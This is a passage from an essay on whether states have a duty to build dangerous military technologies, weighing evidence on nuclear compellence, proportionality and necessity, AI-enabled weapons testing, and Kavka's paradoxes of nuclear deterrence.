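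They attribute this to the limits of nuclear weapons. States that make compellent threats often want territory, the return of hostages or a change of policy. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city but cannot occupy it or free hostages. Using one would also expose the attacker to sanctions and isolation, and might lead other states to build their own. A state might accept these consequences to save itself, but a state making a compellent threat rarely has its survival at stake, so its target has good reason to doubt that it would follow through. Britain's nuclear arsenal did not get Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, and the American arsenal did not get Iran to release the embassy hostages it took in 1979.

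However, nuclear challengers succeeded only ten times, so reclassifying three of their failures as successes would raise their success rate from 20% to about 27%.

### Why other studies disagree

Matthew Kroenig, writing in the same issue of *International Organization* as Sechser and Fuhrmann (CNAS 2014), found instead that the state with the larger nuclear arsenal was more likely to win a crisis. On the blog Duck of Minerva, he calls the finding "strong and unambiguous" and says it holds both among all states and among nuclear-armed states alone. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had argued in 2009 that nuclear weapons help states succeed in confrontations even if they do not "use" them.

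Kroenig, like Beardsley and Asal, used the International Crisis Behavior dataset, which Sechser and Fuhrmann think is unsuitable for studying coercion. They cite an analysis that found no coercive threat in about 85% of the dataset's crisis observations. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers used American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The dataset records this as a victory for the United States and a defeat for the Soviet Union, although the Americans had demanded nothing from the Soviets.

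The dataset also does not separate victories won by threats from victories won by fighting. For example, the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991 by fighting, after their threat had failed. Kroenig replies that the dataset is well established and that every dataset has limitations.

Sechser and Fuhrmann have the better measure of whether threats work. But the duty Pfaff describes is to protect citizens, and citizens who lose a province to an invasion are no better off than those who surrender it under threat. A broader measure of who wins crises could be useful for assessing that duty, if it left out cases like the Congo.

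Both sides also face the difficulty that stronger states may demand more. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example of 500 crises in which strong states demand 90% of what is in dispute, and 500 in which weak states demand 30%. If half the demands in each group succeed, the success rates are equal, although the strong states gain three times as much. Sechser and Fuhrmann checked for a related problem and found that nuclear states were less likely than others to make demands about territory or leadership (51% against 72%). That suggests nuclear states were not choosing harder disputes, but it does not show how much territory they demanded.

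Beardsley raised another objection in H-Diplo | ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*. States that are ambitious or located in dangerous regions are more likely to build nuclear weapons, so their record may reflect their ambition or location as well as their arsenals.

Downes and Glaser (2026), in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, argue that both camps neglect how states choose whether to enter crises. If both sides can see a confrontation coming, the weaker or less committed one can back out. The remaining crises tend to involve well-matched states, and the size of their arsenals is a poor predictor of who will win. A challenger with a large nuclear advantage should do better when its threat surprises the target, because the target has had no chance to back out. In a 2024 draft, *Compelling with the Bomb*, they put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%.

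On this evidence, nuclear-armed rivals can sometimes compel a state without nuclear weapons, but nobody has shown that they do so more reliably than rivals with strong conventional forces. That is a weak basis for a general duty to build nuclear weapons. The evidence is less relevant to other technologies, because Sechser and Fuhrmann's explanation depends on how indiscriminate nuclear weapons are and how much a state would suffer for using them. A rival that could switch off a city's electricity for a week, and deny having done it, could carry out its threat with less harm to itself.

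### States that did not build the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Gary Bass (2020), in *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, counts nine today and notes that many others could build them but have chosen not to. If having a nuclear rival gives every capable state a duty to its citizens to build nuclear weapons, then Japan and South Korea have neglected that duty for decades.

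The Japanese have a good reply, that the United States has promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. An alliance like this can fulfill a state's duty to protect its citizens without the state building anything. But it doesn't show that people can be safe without nuclear weapons, since an ally holds the weapons on their behalf. It also makes their safety depend on American decisions. If the American promise became unreliable, a Japanese government would have to reconsider what it owed its citizens.

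A treaty can also help a state that lacks a dangerous technology by keeping its neighbours from acquiring it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and states with them promise to pursue disarmament. Bass thinks the nuclear powers have not kept their promise. The non-nuclear states may still be safer than if all their neighbours had built the bomb.

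South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons by 1991. In the 1980s it had demanded that neighbouring countries stop supporting the African National Congress. Sechser and Fuhrmann code all of these demands as failures, so South Africa lost little power to coerce other states by disarming. But the case is a poor test because South Africa had kept its arsenal secret.

Ukraine is the hardest case for the view that alliances and treaties are enough. It inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and agreed to give them up under American and Russian pressure. In the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use or threaten force against it. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. Bass calls the deal "a disastrous counterexample" to the security that Japan and South Korea get from a reliable ally.

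People disagree about whether Ukraine gave up a working deterrent. The warheads were on its territory, but Moscow controlled the codes for launching the long-range missiles. Some think Ukraine lost little, because it would have had to replace those controls and maintain the warheads without Russian help. Others reply that Ukraine had physical possession of the weapons and a large missile industry, and could eventually have solved these problems. As early as 1993, the political scientist John Mearsheimer argued for a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent.

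If the sceptics are right about the codes, Ukraine would have had to build a deterrent rather than keep one. Russia would then have had a reason to attack before Ukraine finished it, and Bass notes that small arsenals tempt enemies in this way. A working Ukrainian bomb might or might not have prevented the later invasions. China fought American forces in Korea in 1950, and Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, although the United States and Israel had nuclear weapons.

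The Ukrainian government did not clearly fail its citizens in 1994, since both the arsenal it could have kept and the promise it accepted instead were doubtful. But the case shows that not every agreement fulfills a state's duty. Japan has a promise to fight from an ally, the United States, whereas the crucial promise to Ukraine came from Russia, the state most likely to attack it. Russia later took Crimea with troops, not by pressuring Ukraine to hand it over, so a duty that concerned only coerced concessions would not have covered what Ukraine most needed protection from.

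### The moral arguments for getting the bomb

Bass examines six arguments that governments and scholars have made for acquiring nuclear weapons. One is the argument from consistency, that if some states may have them, others may too. Bass replies that one person's wrongdoing does not justify everyone else's, and that one neighbour buying a flamethrower is no reason for the whole street to buy one. He adds that if the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed each other in 1962, few people elsewhere would have complained that the two had unfairly kept the bomb to themselves.

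Bass gives even less weight to the argument from national prestige, because the rest of humanity would have to accept a risk for one country's glory. A government that wants to show off its scientists could have them look for a cure for a fatal brain disease. He gives more weight to the claim that democracies can be trusted with the bomb because they answer to their voters. But a nuclear crisis may leave no time to convene a parliament, so even in a democracy the decision may fall to one person or a small group.

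Some scholars argue that the spread of nuclear weapons would bring peace. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and William Riker concluded that the chance of war between states falls to zero once all of them have the bomb. Bass objects that spreading these weapons means accepting a small chance of annihilation in return for a lower chance of conventional war, and that nobody knows the odds well enough to make that trade with confidence. He asks whether it would be right to risk a 20% chance of nuclear war to prevent a 60% chance of a conventional attack. Nuclear weapons may also embolden the states that have them, as some scholars think they emboldened Pakistan in the Kargil War against India.

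Bass finds self-defence and supreme emergency the most convincing arguments, though both have sharp limits. Self-defence cannot justify every government in protecting itself, because some, such as North Korea's, torment the people they claim to defend. A state defending itself also still has duties to foreigners. Most states have other ways to seek security, and Bass would require even Israel and Pakistan, which have the strongest claims, to show that they had tried every practical option for peace.

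The philosopher Michael Walzer uses the term "supreme emergency" for imminent defeat by an enemy as terrible as Nazi Germany. Such an emergency may permit a state to break rules that otherwise bind it. Bass worries that states will claim a supreme emergency before one exists and keep their weapons long after it ends. India began building its nuclear infrastructure in 1948, soon after independence. Pfaff rejects the supreme emergency argument altogether for new technologies, because states usually decide to develop them long before any war.

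Bass sets his own standard by describing the "least bad" state that might acquire the bomb. It would face a supreme emergency, have exhausted reasonable alternatives, answer to its citizens, refuse to use the weapon for blackmail or to help others build one, and work to disarm once the danger passed. He thinks probably no strategic arsenal today would meet this standard.

This is a standard for permission, but in the extreme case permission nearly amounts to a duty. If a government may build a weapon and has no other way to save its people from extermination, it is hard to see what would excuse it for refusing, unless building the weapon would do even greater harm to others.

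### From resisting to building

Most threats fall short of extermination, and a government facing one of these has other ways to resist besides building the technology. Refusing the demand may be safer than it looks. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state would hurt the attacker more than most concessions would benefit it.

Building the same weapon helps only if the rival expects the state to retaliate and fears the retaliation more than it wants the concession. That is plausible if the rival threatens to destroy the state, but less so if it wants a small island or a change in trade policy. Retaliation also doesn't help the people the first attack has already hurt. If a rival threatens to black out a state's capital, the ability to black out the rival's capital might deter the attack, but backup generators would keep the hospitals running if the attack happened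 anyway.

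## How much risk can a duty to build justify?

Backup generators are an easy case because they protect a hospital without endangering anyone abroad. Building a dangerous technology must also be necessary and proportionate. It is necessary only if there is no adequate, less harmful alternative, and proportionate only if the expected harm is not excessive relative to the good the state seeks. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), the philosopher Thomas Hurka illustrates the difference with two wars against Iraq. Before the Gulf War of 1991, some critics objected on grounds of proportionality, predicting a wider conflict across the Middle East. Many critics of the 2003 invasion argued that it was unnecessary because UN inspections could have eliminated any weapons of mass destruction just as well.

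If building fails the test of necessity, the state should protect its citizens in some other way. There may be no other way if building fails the test of proportionality, and the state may then have to leave its citizens less safe than building would make them.

### Preventing a disadvantage

Soldiers often call a measure necessary if it achieves its purpose with the least time, money and loss of life. In *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies*, Pfaff argues that this standard allows too much. Suppose an air force gives tired pilots amphetamines. This may be the most efficient way to fly a certain number of missions, but the air force could fly just as many by training more crews or moving its bases closer to the targets. Under that standard, the air force could break any rule against drugging pilots whenever following it would take more time, money or lives.

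Pfaff requires states to consider every "sustainable" option, meaning one good enough to offset the adversary's advantage, even if it is not the best. If such an option breaks no moral norm, the state should prefer it to a more efficient option that does. He does not require states to consider every conceivable option, since some would be too expensive to keep funding.

Pfaff also requires the technology to prevent a disadvantage, because gaining an advantage does not justify the suffering it may cause. He takes this condition from Einstein's worry about a German bomb, which would have made the Allies' other ways of winning ineffective. But any advantage for one state puts its rivals at a disadvantage, so almost any government could claim to meet the condition. If a country's technological lead shrinks from ten years to two, its generals will say it has lost ground, even though it is still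 ahead. Pfaff specifies a disadvantage "that an adversary would likely be able to exploit", which helps because a smaller lead does not by itself expose a country to coercion.

It is harder to say how much less effective a safer alternative must be before a state may reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) describes a victim who can either kill his attacker, with a 90% chance of saving his own life, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10% chance. Killing seems necessary here, but perhaps not if breaking the arm would work 70% of the time. The extra harm falls on the attacker, whereas an accident with a dangerous technology would harm people who had attacked nobody. A state should therefore be willing to give up more effectiveness to avoid such an accident than the victim would have to give up to spare his attacker.

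Pfaff does not apply his own test very strictly to the American nuclear weapons in Europe. He says NATO could have matched the Soviet army by introducing a draft and spending more on defence, but that the expense and social disruption probably made this not worthwhile. Yet a draft looks like the kind of burdensome but bearable alternative that his test is supposed to favour. Several NATO countries conscripted soldiers during the Cold War, so they could evidently bear some of the burden.

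A government may also be responsible for its lack of alternatives. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a victim could stop his attacker with a Taser, but destroys it and then has only a gun. Shooting the attacker doesn't seem necessary in the usual sense. The same seems true if the victim knew an attack was likely and deliberately left the Taser at home. A government would be in a similar position if it let an alliance lapse to save money and then announced that only a dangerous weapon could protect the country. The philosopher Daniel Schwartz argues that the victim may still be allowed to shoot, because his own death would be the greater evil. Citizens likewise shouldn't have to die because their government was negligent. But foreigners whom the weapon would also put at risk could fairly ask why they should be endangered by that negligence.

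### Emergencies that are still years away

Pfaff argues that governments cannot invoke Walzer's supreme emergency to justify a new technology, because the threat they foresee may be grave but isn't yet imminent. Walzer's permission also ends as soon as defeat is no longer imminent.

A weapon that takes ten years to build is useless to a government that can't start until an invasion is imminent. This is a good reason not to require imminence, and Pfaff doesn't, replacing the supreme emergency with his own condition about preventing a disadvantage. But imminence matters in Walzer's argument because when an enemy is about to win, the danger is fairly certain and few alternatives remain. Ten years earlier, the rival might still change its government or sign a treaty, and the threatened state has time to find allies. A state that wants to build that early therefore needs good evidence about the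 rival and has to take the alternatives more seriously.

Even if the emergency were real, a temporary permission would be better suited to using an existing weapon than to inventing one. An army can stop bombing cities when the emergency ends, but its scientists will still know how to build the weapon.

### Three conditions on the harm

The law of war's proportionality rule covers individual attacks. As EJIL: Talk!'s *Joint Symposium* explains, commanders must weigh the incidental harm they expect from an attack against the military advantage they anticipate from that same attack. Pfaff thinks a decision to introduce a new technology should take more into account. He accepts that dropping two atomic bombs on Japan was probably proportionate if the only alternative was an invasion, though he still objects that the bombs were indiscriminate. But one could also have expected the weapon to spread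 and start an arms race. He says officials raised these concerns at the time and apparently discounted them.

Pfaff thinks no one can measure such goods and harms exactly, or needs to. For example, a husband who threatens divorce over the choice of dinner has clearly gone too far, even if nobody can say what the right response would be. Pfaff sets three conditions.

1. The outcome the state intends must not be disproportionate.
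2. The state must consider the harms it foresees but does not intend, independently of how likely they are. It must ask whether the technology would still have been worth introducing if the harm occurred, and look for ways to prevent or reduce that harm.
3. The state must have controls on the technology that can limit harms nobody foresaw.

Pfaff illustrates the third condition with the hydrogen bomb. The designers of the atomic bomb may not have foreseen that it would lead to a weapon that could threaten the whole world. He blames people for making no allowance for such failures of imagination, not for the failures themselves.

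The second condition comes from an argument about proportionality under uncertainty in the philosopher Patrick Tomlin's book *Violence in Proportion*. Suppose one defender tries to kill her attacker by a method that has only a 5% chance of killing him. Another tries to break her attacker's finger, which also has a 5% chance of killing him. Both defences would stop the attack. If only the chance of death mattered, trying to kill the attacker would be as proportionate as trying to break his finger. Tomlin finds this hard to accept because the defender's aim also matters, and multiplying a lethal aim by its small chance of success doesn't capture its full significance.

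Tomlin's point is about intended harm, and Pfaff extends it to harm that is only foreseen. The extension needs a separate argument, because the reason for disregarding the odds in the case of the would-be killer does not apply to a laboratory that knows a virus might escape but is not trying to release it. Pfaff puts the requirement more mildly in his list of recommendations, where he says a state should disregard the likelihood of the harms it intends but give "amplified" weight to the ones it only foresees.

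Taken strictly, the second condition rules out building a weapon with even a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, since the weapon would not have been worth building if everyone died. But the condition would also forbid a vaccine laboratory from which a virus could conceivably escape and cause a pandemic. It could even forbid inaction, because a state that declines to build can foresee that a rival might conquer it, and declining would not have been worth it if that happened. If the condition forbids both building and not building, it doesn't help a government choose between them.

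The milder version avoids this problem, but Pfaff does not say how much extra weight a foreseen harm should get. A government could instead ignore any risk below a fixed level, such as 1%. But it could then divide its project into ten stages, each with a 0.9% chance of disaster, and approve them all, even though the overall chance of disaster would be about 8.6%. *In Dubious Battle*, a paper on killing under uncertainty, also rejects fixed thresholds, and favours fitting the ethics of killing into a broader theory of decisions. The most useful part of Pfaff's condition may be the requirement that states look for safeguards even against unlikely disasters.

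### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the odds and on whose harm a government counts. Let *a* be the added chance of a disaster if the state builds, and *H* the harm the disaster would do. Let *L* be the loss from being coerced, *q1* the chance of coercion if the state does not build, and *q2* the chance if it does. Building passes the test if

*a* × *H* < (*q1* − *q2*) × *L*

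The left side is the expected harm that building adds, and the right side is the expected loss that it prevents.

Suppose, using figures invented for illustration, that building would reduce the chance of coercion from 30% to 5%, and that coercion would do the citizens 100 units of harm. Building then prevents an expected loss of 25 units, so the expected harm from building must be below 25. Suppose also that building adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm to the citizens and 20,000 to everyone, including the citizens.

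| What the government counts | Expected harm | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to its citizens | 10 | 25 | Passes |
| Harm to everyone | 200 | 25 | Fails |
| Harm to everyone, with foreigners counting a tenth as much | 29 | 25 | Fails |
| Harm to its citizens, if an alliance would cut the chance of coercion to 10% | 10 | 5 | Fails |

The last row shows why the calculation has to include necessity. With the alliance available, building would reduce the chance of coercion only from 10% to 5%. A government that compared building with doing nothing would credit the weapon with protection that its allies could provide more safely.

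The first row passes because the calculation multiplies the harm by its probability. If Pfaff's second condition were a strict veto, the weapon would fail even in that row, since nobody would accept 1,000 units of harm to avoid losing 100. A government that relies on the first row is gambling on its citizens' behalf. The odds are favourable on these figures, but in one case out of a hundred the citizens would end up far worse off than if the rival had got its way.

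The *added* chance of disaster can also be hard to work out. It could be much smaller than 1% if a rival's project might cause the same disaster and building would make the rival give up, but larger if building made the rival hurry and take less care.

The second row includes harm to everyone but only the citizens' losses from coercion. A government could reasonably object that a rival that bullied one country might go on to bully others, and that those losses should be counted too. But to justify an expected harm of 200, the total loss from coercion would have to be at least 800 units, eight times the loss to the citizens alone. Otherwise the chance of disaster would have to be below one in 800.

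### Risks to people who never agreed

Some philosophers think people may give extra weight to their own interests, or to those of people with whom they have special ties, even when deciding whether to harm someone innocent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the difficulty is keeping this view from permitting too much. If people may put themselves first, it is hard to say why a starving person may not eat a baby to survive. Defenders of the view have proposed further principles to exclude such cases. A government that puts its citizens first faces the same difficulty with harm to foreigners. With the figures above, it would pass the test only if it gave harm to a foreigner less than about 8% of the weight it gave the same harm to a citizen, which would be hard to justify to the foreigner.

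Harm to outsiders may also deserve more weight than the calculation gives it. Suppose someone can stop a murderous attacker only with a grenade that will also injure a bystander. She is permitted to harm the attacker more than he threatened to harm her. But the bystander has kept his right not to be harmed, so the good she achieves must considerably exceed the harm she does to him. *Proportionality in War* gives a similar example, in which a victim may kill a culpable attacker only if no side effects would outweigh saving her life. People living near a weapons laboratory, on either side of a border, are like the bystander. If the benefit had to be five times the harm, a benefit of 25 could justify an expected harm of at most 5, and the weapon would be unjustified in every row of the table.

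Citizens at least get some protection in return for the risk, and in a democracy they can vote against the project. It is less clear how a state can justify the risk to foreigners, who get neither protection nor a vote. Pfaff borrows from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson four things that might justify exposing other people to a risk: their own interest, what they deserve, compensation, and reciprocity. Pfaff uses the list to discuss soldiers, but it can be applied to foreigners too.

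An ally that the weapon would protect may have an interest in accepting the risk, but a neutral neighbour probably doesn't, and it has done nothing to deserve the risk. Reciprocity justifies risks best when everyone imposes similar ones and shares the benefits. Careful drivers sometimes kill people, but the philosopher Jonathan Quong argues that allowing careful driving has such large overall benefits that nobody has a right against others doing it. Two nuclear-armed rivals might defend the risks they impose on each other in a similar way, but this wouldn't justify the risk to a small island state with no weapons, which would bear part of the risk from both arsenals and impose none in return.

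That leaves compensation, which a state could pay for the risk or only if harm occurred. For example, it could pay its neighbours a yearly fee or set aside money to clean up after a leak. This would be reasonable for a small accident, but a large one would kill many of the people owed compensation and might leave the state too damaged to pay the rest.

Requiring the consent of everyone affected would go too far, because no country could then run a chemical plant near a border or let its aircraft fly over another. But someone harmed as the lesser evil keeps the right that the harm infringes, which explains why many philosophers think he is owed compensation. Some also think he may use force to resist. If they are right, a neighbour could be justified in sabotaging a laboratory that its owner was justified in running. A government that defends its weapon as the lesser evil should therefore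 be slow to call such a neighbour an aggressor.

### Harms that nobody can calculate

All of this assumes that somebody can estimate the harm, which the philosopher John Forge denies. In *Proportionality, just war theory and weapons innovation* (2009), he argues that new weapons always bring harms that nobody can determine before going to war, so nobody can apply the principle of proportionality in advance. His examples are the atomic bomb, the ancient Greek catapult and the AK-47, which may be the clearest. Soviet designers developed the rifle for their own army in the 1940s, but soldiers and guerrillas in many other countries have used it since, and nobody at the time could have estimated how many people it would kill.

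Forge's *The Case Against Weapons Research* (2014) rejects the usual justification for weapons research, that it serves defence and deterrence, because the research produces knowledge. On this view, a weapon's design can outlast the war it was meant for and the government that paid for it, and its designers cannot know who will use it. *The Real Costs of War*, also by Forge, adds that states pursue their own interests, so nobody can be sure they will not use a new weapon for aggression.

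Forge also gives what he calls a practical argument. Designing weapons is wrong unless it is justified, and the designer needs that justification when she decides whether to join the project. She doesn't have the information she needs at that point, even if the weapon later turns out to prevent more harm than it causes. Forge admits a possible exception for wars whose harms and benefits people can estimate well. But he thinks these are short wars fought by coalitions with overwhelming force, where there is neither the need nor the time to design new weapons.

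One reply is that refusing to build also has consequences that nobody can calculate. If ignorance of the distant future makes it wrong to build, it might seem to make it wrong to refuse as well. Forge could answer that only the builder brings a new means of harm into the world, so only the builder has to justify herself. That answer is convincing for a designer who has not promised anyone a weapon, but less so for a government, which already owes its citizens protection and would have to justify leaving them without it.

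A government may also be able to decide without a precise estimate. Suppose that in the worked example it knows only that building adds between a 0.1% and a 5% chance of disaster. If it counts only harm to its own citizens, the expected harm is between 1 and 50, so it can't tell whether building stays within the limit of 25. If it counts harm to everyone, the expected harm is between 20 and 1,000, which exceeds the limit for nearly the whole range. A rough estimate can therefore be enough to rule a weapon out, which is all Pfaff needs when he treats proportionality as a limit on what states may do. It will less often show that a state *must* build, because the weapon would have to pass even on the pessimistic figures, or the government would need some reason to set them aside.

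Forge's argument is also stronger for some technologies than for others. A country that obtains the design for a nuclear weapon still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and governments can guard these materials and watch for attempts to make them. But a scientist can email the genetic sequence of a virus to anyone. The controls that Pfaff demands are therefore at least possible for nuclear weapons, but it is difficult to see what controls could apply to a genetic sequence once it had left the laboratory.

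### Duties while building

In *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (2023), Mitt Regan of Georgetown Law and the philosopher Jovana Davidovic discuss weapons that use AI to find, identify or choose targets. They think a state is justified in developing these weapons to protect its people, but only if it fulfils two duties of just preparation for war.

The first is to test a weapon rigorously before deploying it and check that it can comply with international law. AI systems can be brittle, meaning they stop working properly outside the circumstances they were made for, and their operators may not notice. Regan and Davidovic recommend that armies introduce such weapons gradually, much as hospitals let junior doctors take on riskier tasks without supervision as they gain experience. They also want testers to compare each system with the alternatives, including a human doing the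 same job. A state that did this would keep checking whether the weapon was necessary.

They concede that nobody can test such a weapon in every situation it might meet. It may therefore be necessary to give up precise estimates of risk, accept some chance of failure, and make sure the weapon fails "gracefully", without causing harm or endangering the wider operation. This is a partial answer to Forge, because engineers can sometimes limit a failure that they can't predict. For example, a drone that loses track of its target could fly home. But a virus that escapes from a laboratory does not fail gracefully. Tests before deployment also come too late for a technology that could cause a disaster during development.

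The second duty is to avoid setting off a security dilemma, because frightened rivals might rush to deploy weapons they have not tested. Regan and Davidovic argue that AI makes this more likely because it is software and one state cannot easily see what another has. They advise governments not to boast of a decisive advantage or talk about an arms race. Governments should also publish the principles they follow and explain how they test their weapons, and might eventually let outsiders observe a system in operation. Sharing safety methods could help a rival build more reliable weapons, and a state would have to weigh that against the danger of facing unreliable ones.

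This second duty can affect whether a state should build. Suppose the state in the worked example announces that its new weapon will let it dominate the region. This alarms its rival, so building the weapon reduces the chance of coercion only from 30% to 22%. It then prevents an expected loss of 8, which is less than the expected harm of 10 to the state's own citizens.

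## Can there be a duty to hold a weapon that it would be wrong to use?

A weapon can protect a country without being fired, as long as the country's rivals believe its government would fire it. But suppose firing it would be wrong. If a nuclear attack had already destroyed most of a country, a strike on the attacker's cities would kill millions of people who had no part in the decision, without bringing anyone back. The philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), adds that such a strike would not even serve the interests of the country launching it. So the government seems to need to intend, or at least appear to intend, something it should never do. If that intention is itself wrong, it is hard to see how a state could have a duty to build a weapon that depends on it.

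Gregory Kavka set out the problem in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978). In his book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he reduced it to three claims that all look right but cannot all be true.

- It would be wrong to retaliate if the attack came.
- It is permissible to form the intention to retaliate, because nothing else will reliably prevent the attack.
- If it would be wrong to do something in certain circumstances, it is wrong to form the intention to do it in those circumstances.

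Kavka calls the last claim the Wrongful Intentions Principle. He thinks the American Catholic bishops, in their pastoral letter on nuclear weapons, accepted all three without noticing the conflict. The French bishops seem to have taken a similar position in 1983. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, they held that the West had to threaten the Soviet Union with mass destruction, and that carrying out the threat would be a sin.

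### Kavka's case against the principle

The principle seems obvious in ordinary life. A man who loads his gun to murder his neighbour, then finds that the neighbour has just died of a heart attack, is about as bad as a murderer. He is not much better if he resolves to kill the neighbour at the next insult and the neighbour happens not to insult him again.

Kavka argues that the principle fails in what he calls a special deterrent situation. A defender is in this situation if he reasonably and correctly believes four things. First, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if an extremely harmful and unjust offence occurs, in order to prevent that offence. Second, the intention would very likely prevent it. Third, the harms on both sides are very large, and retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the offence or less. Fourth, if the offence happened anyway, he would have conclusive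 moral reasons not to retaliate. In the later book, Kavka replaced the comparison of harms with a requirement that the balance of harms and probabilities strongly favour having the intention.

He adds the moral premise that one should do whatever has the best expected results when an enormous amount of harm is at stake and people will probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, as long as this carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil. It follows that the defender should form the intention but should not act on it.

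Under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, whether an intention is wrong depends only on the act intended. That is usually fair, because most intentions affect the world only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the act never takes place. The defender may have no wish to retaliate, though he accepts some risk that he will.

Kavka's premise is about what one *should* do, so his argument supports a duty and not only a permission. A government that really was in a special deterrent situation would have a duty to form the intention, and presumably to acquire the weapon needed to carry it out. Unlike Pfaff's argument from the social contract, Kavka's does not depend on whose citizens are in danger, because it includes harm to everyone.

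Kavka argues that a rational and morally good person could not form the intention to retaliate, because she would see conclusive reasons against acting on it. To fulfil the duty, she would first have to make herself worse, perhaps through re-education that left her preferring revenge to the lives of innocent people. Kavka concludes that it can be right to corrupt oneself. It can also be wrong for those who are already partly corrupt to reform, and he suggests that the nuclear powers may be an example. A government could avoid corrupting its leaders by giving control of the weapons to officers who are eager to punish, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. But those officers may also be too ready to believe a false alarm.

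### Gunmen, missiles and a vial of toxin

Kavka's critics have mostly tried to show that a wrongful threat stays wrongful even if it is likely to work. James Sterba gives the example of a gunman who threatens to shoot you unless you hand over your money. He too hopes he will not have to shoot. Kavka replies that the gunman isn't preventing a grave injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it back today to pay for an operation that would save his child's life, it would be less clear that he was doing wrong. The reply is fair, but it depends on his having no other way to pay for the operation.

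The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whose argument Kavka discusses, imagines two defences against missiles. One can send half of the incoming missiles back, but only to their launch sites. The other can send them anywhere, and its owner chooses the enemy's cities as targets. If the enemy's launch sites are near its cities, the two defences might kill the same number of civilians. Dworkin would permit only the first, because the owner of the second uses the danger to civilians as a means of preventing an attack.

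Kavka thinks this may show that the first owner is a better person, but not that the second acts wrongly, since the danger is very unlikely to kill anyone. He compares the second owner to someone who throws a stick of dynamite out of a window just before it explodes, even though it might injure passers-by. The comparison leaves out what bothers Dworkin, because a government that aims at cities needs people to be living in them, while the person throwing the dynamite would be glad to find the street empty.

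David Gauthier instead defends deterrence by arguing that retaliation would be rational. He thinks that if it is rational to form an intention, it must be rational to carry it out. Applied to morality, this would mean that a government permitted to threaten a city is also permitted to destroy it if the threat fails. Kavka answers with a puzzle. Someone offers you a million dollars, payable tomorrow morning, if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you very sick for a day. You have good reason to form the intention, but by the afternoon you already have the money and have no reason to drink. An intention can therefore be worth having without being worth carrying out. In *Devil's Bargains*, David Lewis sides with Kavka but warns that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical.

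### Keeping the weapon without deciding to use it

Perhaps a state can hold nuclear weapons without intending a massacre. If retaliation would be catastrophic, even a small chance of it should deter a rival, so simply having the weapons may be enough. A government could then leave open what it would do if attacked, or it could plan to strike only military and economic targets far from cities. If either policy worked, a state could have a duty to hold the weapons without having to form that intention.

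Kavka concedes that nobody knows whether these policies would deter less well. He still hesitates to rely on them, because nuclear deterrence must never fail, and it must work against reckless leaders as well as cautious ones. A government might not recognise a reckless leader in time to make its threats harsher, just as the Western democracies took years to recognise what Hitler was. A rival could also defeat the policy of sparing cities by moving its most valuable factories and bases into them. If the gentler policy made war more likely, it could endanger the civilians it was meant to spare, since fallout spreads and commanders may not keep to their plans.

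These are reasons for caution, but they are hard to reconcile with Kavka's own definition. A special deterrent situation exists only if the defender *probably* must form the wrongful intention to deter an attack. If nobody knows whether a milder policy would deter as well, a government can't be confident that it is in such a situation. Its ignorance may excuse it for keeping the harsher policy, but is a poor basis for a duty to keep it.

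### Renunciation at any price

John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, three Catholic philosophers, reject any of these policies that threatens innocent people. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), they accept that the West has a duty to defend its communities against the Soviet Union. But they hold that intending to kill the innocent is always wrong, whatever good it might achieve. They argue that Western deterrence rests on that intention, because it threatens to exchange city for city and, in the end, to retaliate against the whole population.

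They do not think bluffing helps. A president might privately resolve never to give the order, but the submarine crews don't know that and have to be ready to fire when told to. The same objection applies to a government that leaves its decision open, because the people who operate its weapons must already intend to obey.

Michael Walzer would allow an exception, in a supreme emergency, to the rule against killing the innocent. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez reply that allowing it means judging an act by its consequences, and they argue that consequentialism, the theory that only consequences make acts right or wrong, is false and even incoherent. Even if they are right about consequentialism, the exception might still be justified. One can believe that killing the innocent is wrong because it violates their rights, but that those rights can be overridden when the alternative is bad enough. Kavka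 notes that several non-consequentialist philosophers hold such a view.

Finnis, Boyle and Grisez expected that if the West gave up its deterrent, the Soviet Union would use its nuclear monopoly to extract concessions. At best the West would end up like Finland, which deferred to Moscow in its foreign policy, and at worst like Poland or Czechoslovakia. A reviewer in the New York Review of Books thought they overrated this danger, because the Soviet Union was struggling to manage the countries it already controlled. The Soviet Union collapsed four years after the book appeared. But their conclusion does not depend on such forecasts. Grisez had already argued in *Radical Thoughts on Nuclear Deterrence* that nothing the Soviet Union might do could justify keeping the deterrent, and that everyone who shared the intention to kill should repent and help to dismantle it at once.

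On this view, the duty to protect citizens includes fighting and killing invaders, but it never extends to a deterrent of this kind. Similarly, a surgeon with a duty to save her patient has no duty to take a kidney from an unwilling stranger. Kavka designed his premise to be compatible with an absolute ban on killing innocent people, since it permits only a small risk of killing them. He therefore disagrees with Finnis, Boyle and Grisez about whether the ban also covers intending to kill.

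### Counting the dead

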